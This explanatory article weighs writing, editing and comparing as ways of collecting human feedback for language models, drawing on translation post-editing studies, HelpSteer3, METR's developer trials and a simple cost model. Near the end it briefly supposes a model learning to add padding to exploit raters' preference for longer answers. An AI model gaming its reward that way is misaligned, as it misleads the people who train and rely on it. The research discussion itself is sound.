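The best measurements come from translation, where correcting machine output is a long-established job called post-editing. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) timed translators of German banking and finance texts with and without machine translation. Both groups could reuse stored translations of earlier sentences. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) and *DivEMT* (2022) compared post-editing with translating from scratch, and *DivEMT* tested two translation systems of different quality.

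| Translation | Increase in speed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| German to French | 60% | 37% |
| German to Italian | 9% | 8% |
| English to Hindi | 172% | 63% |
| Into Ukrainian, one system | 71% | 42% |
| Into Ukrainian, the other system | 14% | 12% |

The differences between people were even larger. In the Hindi study, one translator was 7% slower when editing and another was 410% faster. A developer who times only two or three editors could therefore misjudge whether editing saves time, and how much.

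All of these systems are several years old, so editors should save more time with today's translations. But someone still has to read the text, and *DivEMT* cites earlier findings that slight improvements to an already good translation save hardly any extra time.

Editing may save less work when the source is long. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) suggests that people rarely post-edit summaries partly because an editor has to read the whole document to correct its summary, and by then might as well write one. Doctors who correct a note about their own consultation don't have this problem because they were there. Similarly, the person who negotiated the lease might spot the wrong rent in the warehouse report immediately, while someone hired to edit the report would have to study the lease.

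### Marking errors without correcting them

People can also mark errors without correcting them. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) found that marking errors in translated TED talks took people significantly less effort than correcting them, and the marks still improved a translation model.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method for evaluation. Raters highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The usual alternative, MQM, also requires them to categorize every error. The typical rater took 34 seconds per passage with the new method and 49 with MQM. MQM specialists also cost twice as much per hour.

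The quicker method agreed with an independent, high-quality MQM evaluation on which translation system was better in 94.9% of pairs, the same rate as the researchers' own MQM raters. The researchers had no timing data for raters who only gave a score, so the study doesn't show how much time the highlighting added.

The highlights were less complete than the scores suggest. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the damage only 56% of the time. Raters using MQM marked it 76% of the time. Some raters probably noticed the nonsense and lowered the score without marking it. Two groups using MQM on the same translations also differed widely, marking 0.53 and 3.37 errors per passage. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a marked error, but unmarked text may still contain errors.

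### What editors change and what they leave

Post-editing doesn't seem to make translations much worse. In the banking study, two experts gave the French translations an average score of 4.50 for overall impression whether or not the translators had used machine output. The Italian translations averaged 4.75 without it and 4.88 with it. Each average came from only eight scores, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

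Editors keep most of the machine's wording. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) measured how much of the wording editors kept, on a scale where 1 means the editor changed nothing. Machine translations averaged 0.78. The researchers also slipped in translations by people, which scored 0.92. Since editors changed some words even in these, some of their edits were probably matters of taste.

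The editing software can affect how much people edit. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals correct translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, some with possible errors highlighted. Translators into Italian changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Highlights had the opposite effect on translators into Dutch, who changed 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. A developer who measured quality by the amount of editing could therefore get a different result just by changing the software.

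Highlights did not consistently make the translators faster. Editing still improved the translations overall, and faster editors improved them about as much as slower ones.

### Paying people to edit chatbot answers

The chipmaker NVIDIA collected edits on a much larger scale for language models. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe work by more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on an answer. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most, and a different group edited the answer to follow them. The researchers left out answers that most raters had called perfect, which gave editors nothing to fix, and answers that were no help, which needed a complete rewrite.

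Annotators gave feedback on about 82,000 answers and edited about 14,500. Editing made answers to general questions only 2% longer on average, but it made answers about programming 35% longer, probably because editors added comments and handled unusual cases.

Separating the two jobs revealed a problem with incentives. Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the people giving feedback were right much more often. They suspect that editors avoided raising problems that would take a lot of work to fix, while people giving feedback had no such incentive. The editors' own changes also tended to make answers shorter, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

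The researchers used this data to train one model to give feedback and another to edit. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Most of the words in a human edit come from the original, so a model can imitate edits fairly well by copying. To fix this, the researchers trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad edits and to unedited answers. After reinforcement learning, the editing model stopped returning answers unchanged.

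On Arena Hard, an automatically scored test of difficult prompts, adding the two models raised a strong 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. Editing without feedback lowered it to 84.5. These differences are close to the margin of error. However, a version that generated and edited many answers and chose the best scored 92.7, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at the time.

People were less decisive. On 44 prompts, they preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same the other 21 times. If editing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

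Wang and colleagues also skipped prompts that called for more than 2,000 words, because these would have taken more effort than their contracts with vendors covered. Both warehouse reports would have exceeded that limit.

### Edits that a model should not imitate

An editor may use information that was not in the model's input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which an AI product had drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have seen a new test result or remembered a conversation. But if developers train a model to write about test results that are missing from its input, it may learn to make them up.

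Real edits of medical notes are private, so the researchers simulated them for 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 revised drafts from three small models to match the summaries that clinicians had actually written. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries cover more of what clinicians considered important, but it also made the summaries less accurate. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy.

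Nurse practitioners checked the results for 10 hospital stays. In 8 of them, the original model's summary was better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did at least as well as the original in 9. The summaries were short, but comparisons took about 20 minutes on average, presumably because the nurse practitioners had to check the patient's records.

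Using the edits as comparisons would not solve this problem, since the preferred version would still contain the unsupported addition. If the retailer had agreed a discount by phone and typed it into Report B, either kind of training could teach the model to invent discounts. Developers need to filter out such edits or give the model the missing information. Jeong and colleagues used a filter that was also built on GPT-5.5. In the cases checked for one model, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether an edit had support, so it would let some unsupported edits through.

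### Dividing a budget between writing and comparing

Developers who pay for data have to decide how many demonstrations to buy. Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations worked best for small budgets, and that choosing the right mix of data could help more than adding examples. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

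Leaving out demonstrations hurt performance most in mathematics, probably because the untrained models often gave an answer without working, and comparisons alone did not reliably teach them the required step-by-step format. Starting with demonstrations, which took less than 10% of the budget, raised scores by 15% to 20%.

The researchers also simulated different prices, with a demonstration costing anywhere from a fifth as much as a comparison to ten times as much. In published figures, a human demonstration costs $0.50 to $1 and a comparison about $0.67. Except with small budgets, it was usually best to collect some demonstrations first and spend most of the money on comparisons, unless demonstrations cost much less.

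Short answers take longer to write than to compare, as OpenAI's 2021 timings showed, so cheap demonstrations of them are unusual. But a report that someone has already corrected for their own use costs a developer very little, while an expert may need over an hour to compare two long pieces of work. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best mix for a large model could be different.

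Demonstrations can also supply comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduced DITTO, a method that treats a person's writing as better than anything the model produces for the same task. It can then pair each demonstration with many of the model's attempts, and no rater has to read them. In a user study, people wrote only four demonstrations and found this easier than describing what they wanted. DITTO's outputs won 68.8% of comparisons with other methods' outputs, while plain imitation won 55.5% and prompts that the users had refined won 46.9%.

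### Does repairing AI work beat working alone?

Editing saves time only if repairing a draft is quicker than starting again. The GDPval analysis assumed that a professional would redo any unsatisfactory work from scratch, so it couldn't show whether repairing is quicker. Researchers have gathered more direct evidence by randomly allowing or forbidding programmers to use AI on their own projects.

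METR, a research organization that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%.

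The size of the slowdown depends on the calculation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the same tasks also support an estimate that developers spent 24% more hours in total when they used AI. With a more cautious method for such a small group, the range around the 19% estimate just includes zero. Developers also spent about 5 minutes more per task on fixes after review when they had used AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

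The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it can't determine from the trial by how much.

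In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Timing people at work is therefore a more reliable way to choose between editing and writing than asking them how fast they are.

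These trials measured whole tasks, in which developers could use AI as they liked, including asking it questions and accepting, repairing or discarding its code. The results don't isolate the time needed to repair one finished draft, and they are even less informative about choosing between two drafts.

### When the model writes better than the editor

Models now often write better than the people they imitate, so those people's skill has become a serious limit. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026), for example, cites research in which models matched or beat people at translating single sentences. In its own tests, models also matched people at correcting machine translations. Paying an average translator to write demonstrations for such a model could easily make it worse.

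But an editor doesn't have to be better than the model at everything. Someone who could never write a report as good as B may still know that landlords in the area quote rent by the quarter. If that person corrects only the rent, the result combines the model's writing with the editor's knowledge. The models in the translation study also didn't consistently benefit from seeing the whole document, so people may still have had an advantage with errors that depend on a distant passage.

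Editing works only if editors know when to stop. If 80% of edits improve the draft, 20% of the resulting comparisons train the model in the wrong direction, and that share will probably grow as drafts get better. Before training on an edit, developers could show a second rater the original and edited versions of the changed passage in random order. The second rater would have far less to read than someone comparing two full reports, though some edits only make sense in the context of the whole draft.

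The limit also matters less when the goal is to write like a particular person. DITTO's users were the best available source on their own style, even if GPT-4 wrote better than some of them.

### Tired editors and missed errors

Editing and writing are hard work, so people doing them should get tired too, but there is little evidence on this. Raters in the Error Span Annotation study sped up by about 0.17 seconds with each passage, which could be due to practice or declining care. Their main complaint was that some documents were too long. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between speed and quality, but they compared fast and slow people, not the same people early and late in the day.

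Editing leaves a more detailed record of effort than choosing. Sarti and colleagues logged every keystroke and the time translators spent on each document. Even with such logs, a researcher can't tell whether someone carefully read a passage they left unchanged. In their study, how often passages stayed unchanged depended strongly on the translator.

An editor can also improve a report's wording but leave its worst mistake in place. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers, in the translations. Editors who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than editors who didn't, so editors without highlights missed errors they could have fixed. Most of the editors nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

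If an editor tidies Report B but misses the wrong rent figure, training the model to imitate the edited version teaches it to repeat the error. Training it on a comparison of the original and edited versions does this much less, because both contain the same figure. But the model then learns only that tidier reports are better, which is about the same as what it would learn from a rater who skimmed.

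Developers can reduce this risk by having one person look for faults and another correct them, as Wang and colleagues did. For the warehouse report, the first person could check every figure against the lease before anyone edits the wording.

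## Calculating when writing or editing beats comparing

A simple model can show what determines whether comparing, editing or writing is fastest. It is only an illustration, and some of the times below are assumptions.

Suppose a rater needs K minutes to take in the shared context, such as the retailer's request and the lease. Checking one candidate takes C minutes and deciding between two takes d. Making corrections takes e minutes, and writing an answer from scratch takes w. The totals are:

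- **Comparing:** K + 2C + d
- **Editing:** K + C + e
- **Writing:** K + w

K appears in all three, so it cancels out. Editing is quicker than comparing when

e < C + d,

because an editor checks one candidate instead of two and can spend the time saved on corrections. Writing is quicker than comparing when

w < 2C + d.

### Length alone does not favor writing

Longer reports take longer to write as well as to read, so length alone doesn't make writing one quicker than reading two. Suppose people write 20 words a minute and read 238, the average for non-fiction in Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024). A 3,000-word report then takes about 13 minutes to read and 150 to write. If deciding takes no time, writing is quicker than comparing only when checking takes more than 75 minutes per report, or about six times as long as reading it. The same factor of six applies to a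 paragraph, because the length cancels out.

A writing speed of 20 words a minute is reasonable for short texts. Raters in OpenAI's book-summary project took 4 minutes to write at most about 95 words. That speed is probably too fast for a research report, because the writer also has to work out what to recommend.

The book project's timings also give a rough value for C. One comparison took 1.5 minutes after the rater had read the passage, so 2C + d = 1.5. When raters compared all three pairs of three summaries, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including a third of the 2.5 minutes spent reading the passage. If they checked each summary only once, C + d was about 0.97. Solving the two equations gives about 32 seconds to check a summary (C) and 26 seconds to decide (d). Reading a summary of the maximum length takes 24 seconds, so checking took about 1.3 times as long as reading.

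Writing is more likely to beat comparing when a person would write much less than the models do. If an expert could answer the retailer in 1,000 words, writing would take 50 minutes. That would be faster than comparing two 3,000-word reports if each took more than 25 minutes to check, which is about twice the time needed to read one.

### A document, a code change and a trace

The table applies the model to one example of each kind of long output. All times are in minutes.

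| | Document | Code change | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context (K) | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Checking one candidate (C) | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Deciding (d) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Making corrections (e) | 20 | 40 | 17 |
| Writing, or doing the task by hand (w) | 374 | 60 | 90 |
| **Total for comparing** | 109 | 125 | 80 |
| **Total for editing** | 85 | 115 | 57 |
| **Total for writing** | 404 | 90 | 95 |

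For the document, the totals for comparing and writing are the averages that Patwardhan and colleagues report for professional work. The split of the 109 minutes and the time for corrections are assumptions. Editing is quicker than comparing if corrections take less than 44 minutes. Twenty minutes might be enough to fix the rent in Report B and recalculate the costs, but rewriting the recommendation could easily take an hour. Corrections may also take longer on bigger tasks, since models' win rates against professionals were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

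In the code example, two models have each written 300 lines to fix a problem that a programmer could solve in 40. The checking time assumes a reading speed close to the one measured in the planted-bug experiment. Writing is quickest because the programmer's own fix is so short. If a hidden test cut checking to 5 minutes per candidate, comparing would take only 45 minutes in total and would be faster than writing or editing.

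Checking the trace takes 35 minutes, in line with the 30 to 40 minutes that raters typically needed to find the cause of one failure. To edit the trace, the rater corrects the step where the failure began and has the agent continue from there. The correction takes 5 minutes, and checking the new steps adds about 12 more if a third of the trace comes after the error.

Editing the trace takes the least time, but only if the rater corrects the right step, and two people who studied the same failure named the same step only about 40% of the time. Comparing the results takes a minute or two if a developer knows the right answer and only one agent found it.

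### How the costs can change

The shared context stops canceling out when raters use it for several comparisons. If an expert compares all three pairs of three documents, the total is K + 3C + 3d, or 162 minutes with the figures above, which is 54 minutes per comparison. Editing one document would take 65 minutes even if the corrections took no time.

The choice also depends on what editors and raters cost. If editors cost twice as much per minute as raters, the 85-minute edit costs as much as 170 minutes of a rater's time, well above the 109 minutes for comparing. Editing would still cost more even if the corrections took no time.

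The second candidate may take less time to check than the first, because the rater already has the lease open and knows where to find the rent. If checking it takes half as long, the time to compare two documents drops to about 92 minutes, and editing is faster only if corrections take less than 27 minutes.

Checking time also depends on how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* argues that a figure for time saved leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. In the paper's experiment, an AI reviewer given an inflated account of the drafter's reliability finished sooner but let wrong figures reach the client.

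The paper recommends reporting a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors. Suppose a rater spends 15 minutes checking each document instead of 35, which saves 40 minutes per two-document comparison but leads to 10 more wrong choices per 100 comparisons. The break-even value is 40 / 0.1 = 400 minutes per wrong choice. The faster check is not worthwhile if a wrong choice does more damage to the model than 400 minutes of rater time could repair.

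### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under strong assumptions, developers can estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement. If two raters are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the formula for one person's repeated choices also gives their agreement:

a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed about 71% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 82%. The accuracy figure is approximate because ties received half credit.

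The lawyers' judgments fit the formula well. Their 55.3% agreement implies an accuracy of 66.3%, close to the actual 66.9%.

The formula gives too high an answer when some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose 42% of pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and raters guess on the rest. Two raters will agree on 42% + 29% = 71% of pairs, as before, but each will be right on only 71%. Agreement also can't distinguish good raters from consistently bad ones, since two people who are each wrong 82% of the time would agree as often as two who are each right 82% of the time.

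### Why bits do not measure training value

Accuracy can be converted into bits of information. If both candidates are equally likely to be better beforehand, a judgment with accuracy p provides

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A perfect judgment provides 1 bit and a coin flip provides none. At 82% accuracy, a judgment provides about 0.33 bits.

Feedback can be compared by how many bits it provides per hour, though this measure alone may not show which kind to buy. The lawyers' judgments provided only about 0.08 bits each but took 1.9 minutes apiece, a rate of about 2.4 bits an hour. The professionals' judgments took 109 minutes each and provided 0.18 bits an hour. By this measure, the lawyers' quick choices were about 13 times as efficient.

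But much of the lawyers' preference for the better documents correlated with length. A developer can measure length for free, so paying lawyers to reveal which document is longer wastes money. One judgment based on the rent table could be worth more than many judgments that only reveal length, because it teaches the model something it can't learn from cheaper signals. Demonstrations, by contrast, contain many bits, but most of them only specify exact wording.

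Robotics researchers use a better measure, which counts only information about the reward function (what the person wants the robot to do). In a simulation from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations provided a lot of this information at first and then leveled off, while comparisons were less efficient but provided more in the end. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under its model of human choice, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons to fill the gaps is at least as informative as the reverse order.

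The best type of feedback can depend on how careful people are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) multiplied the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model by a number β. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose the best option. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A careless demonstrator can do almost anything, and much of it may reveal little about the goal. A comparison limits the person to two options, which researchers can select so that either choice is informative.

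*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that fatigue may change how rational people are, so it may be worth switching the type of feedback partway through. For long reports, having people write in the morning and compare in the afternoon may be the wrong order, because comparing two reports requires a lot of reading and memory. A tired rater might do better correcting a single paragraph. Ghosal and colleagues tested comparisons between short paths on a grid, and they left out the time and effort that each kind of feedback requires.

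Researchers found that they could estimate β in practice by asking people for feedback on tasks where the goal was already known. Pairs of reports with planted errors could serve the same purpose. When the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to underestimate people's reliability, because overestimating it makes the model too confident in their mistakes.

### When more raters make the answer worse

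Treating mistakes as random noise works badly when raters share a shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three systematic biases and fitted β to each. Fitting β helped with two of the biases but not with excessive optimism, and it often did much worse than knowing the bias exactly.

Length can serve as a shortcut of this kind. Suppose a rater picks the longer candidate with probability s and otherwise judges properly, with accuracy p. The chance of a correct choice is then

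- s + (1 − s)p when the longer candidate is better
- (1 − s)p when it is worse.

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.85, these are 92.5% and 42.5%, so the rater does worse than chance on the second kind of pair. The table shows what happens when more people with the same habit vote independently on each pair.

| | Longer is better | Longer is worse | Overall, if longer is better in 70% of pairs | Overall, if longer is better in 30% of pairs |
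|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 92.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Majority of five | 99.6% | 36.1% | 80.6% | 55.2% |
| Majority of a very large group | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Extra votes make the result more predictable, which helps only if the typical rater is right. When the longer report is worse, five raters do worse than one, and a very large group is almost always wrong. Even if longer reports are usually better, a very large group does worse than a single rater, because it always chooses the longer one. With p = 0.85, extra votes help whether the longer report is better or worse only if raters take the shortcut less than about 41% of the time.

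The mix of pairs can change during training. If a model learns to add padding, the longer report in a pair will less often be the better one. If the longer report went from being better in 70% of pairs to 30%, one rater's accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 57.5% without any change in the rater's behavior.

Estimating accuracy from agreement would hide much of the problem. In the 70% case, two such raters would agree on about 76% of pairs, and the earlier formula would estimate their accuracy at 86%. In the 30% case, they would agree on 62%, and the estimate would be 74%. Both estimates are too high, and the error is larger when the shortcut does more harm.

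Raters also use shortcuts that have nothing to do with length, and how often they do so depends on the material. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 52.6% of code reviewers said they trusted the author's reasoning when checking complicated logic in human-written code. Only 15.0% said they trusted AI-written code if it passed its tests. A value of s measured on one kind of work may therefore be wrong for another.

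For the warehouse reports, one person who checks and corrects the rent table would be more useful than five more people who skim, even if the checking and correcting took as long as all five skims combined.

### Published ways to choose the mix

Researchers have built systems that choose among types of feedback, but their measures of human effort leave out much of the work that long outputs require. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a system to decide, for each machine translation, whether to request a full correction, request marks on the correct parts or learn from the translation as it stood. The training objective was the largest improvement in quality per unit of effort.

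Full corrections eventually gave the best translations, with a gain of 0.6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a human translation. The mixed strategies gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with as little as one twenty-third of the effort. However, the researchers simulated the feedback and counted only typed characters and clicks as effort, which amounts to setting K and C to zero in the model above.

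Leaving out reading time greatly exaggerates the percentage of time saved by marking errors in a long report instead of correcting them. Suppose marking the errors takes 2 minutes and correcting them takes 20. Without reading time, marking is ten times as fast. If reading the context and checking the report adds 65 minutes to each task, the totals are 67 and 85 minutes, so marking saves only 21%.

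In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot chooses among feedback formats such as approval, correction, ranking and demonstration. It considers how much of a person's time or mental effort each format takes, how likely the person is to provide it, and how much the robot has learned from it. It also tries formats it has rarely used. But the method assumes that people's feedback is always accurate, which is the assumption most likely to fail when they have to read two long reports. A more realistic version would lower the value of a comparison as the outputs get longer.

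*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) looked for all the ways to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons that work nearly as well as the best one. On most tasks, developers could vary the share spent on demonstrations across 55% to 75% of the possible range and keep at least 90% of the best performance. The workable range generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, up to ten times the price of a comparison. The paper suggests testing five divisions on a small model and using the middle of the range that works. With a 10% tolerance, this gave an acceptable division for the larger model in 97.1% of cases.

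They did not test the case where writing beats comparing, which is when demonstrations cost less than comparisons. They also based their main conclusions on budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because smaller budgets gave noisy results. Budgets for expert work may never be that large. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a task costs an average of $361 to complete and $86 to review, so $100,000 would buy about 277 demonstrations or 1,163 comparisons. At that scale, a developer would have to test the mix of demonstrations and comparisons directly.

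A developer could also pay for AI judgments rather than human ones. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 for each comparison by GPT-4o, so the $86 for one expert review would buy roughly 78,000 of them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal budgets. AI-generated data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data needed a budget about 100 times larger to match it on helpfulness, and never matched it on summarization.

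These results make it hard to justify paying people for routine comparisons, but AI judges can share people's preference for longer outputs. If AI judges also overlook the incorrect rent, 78,000 of their judgments could favor Report B as consistently as the judgments of a large group of people who skimmed.
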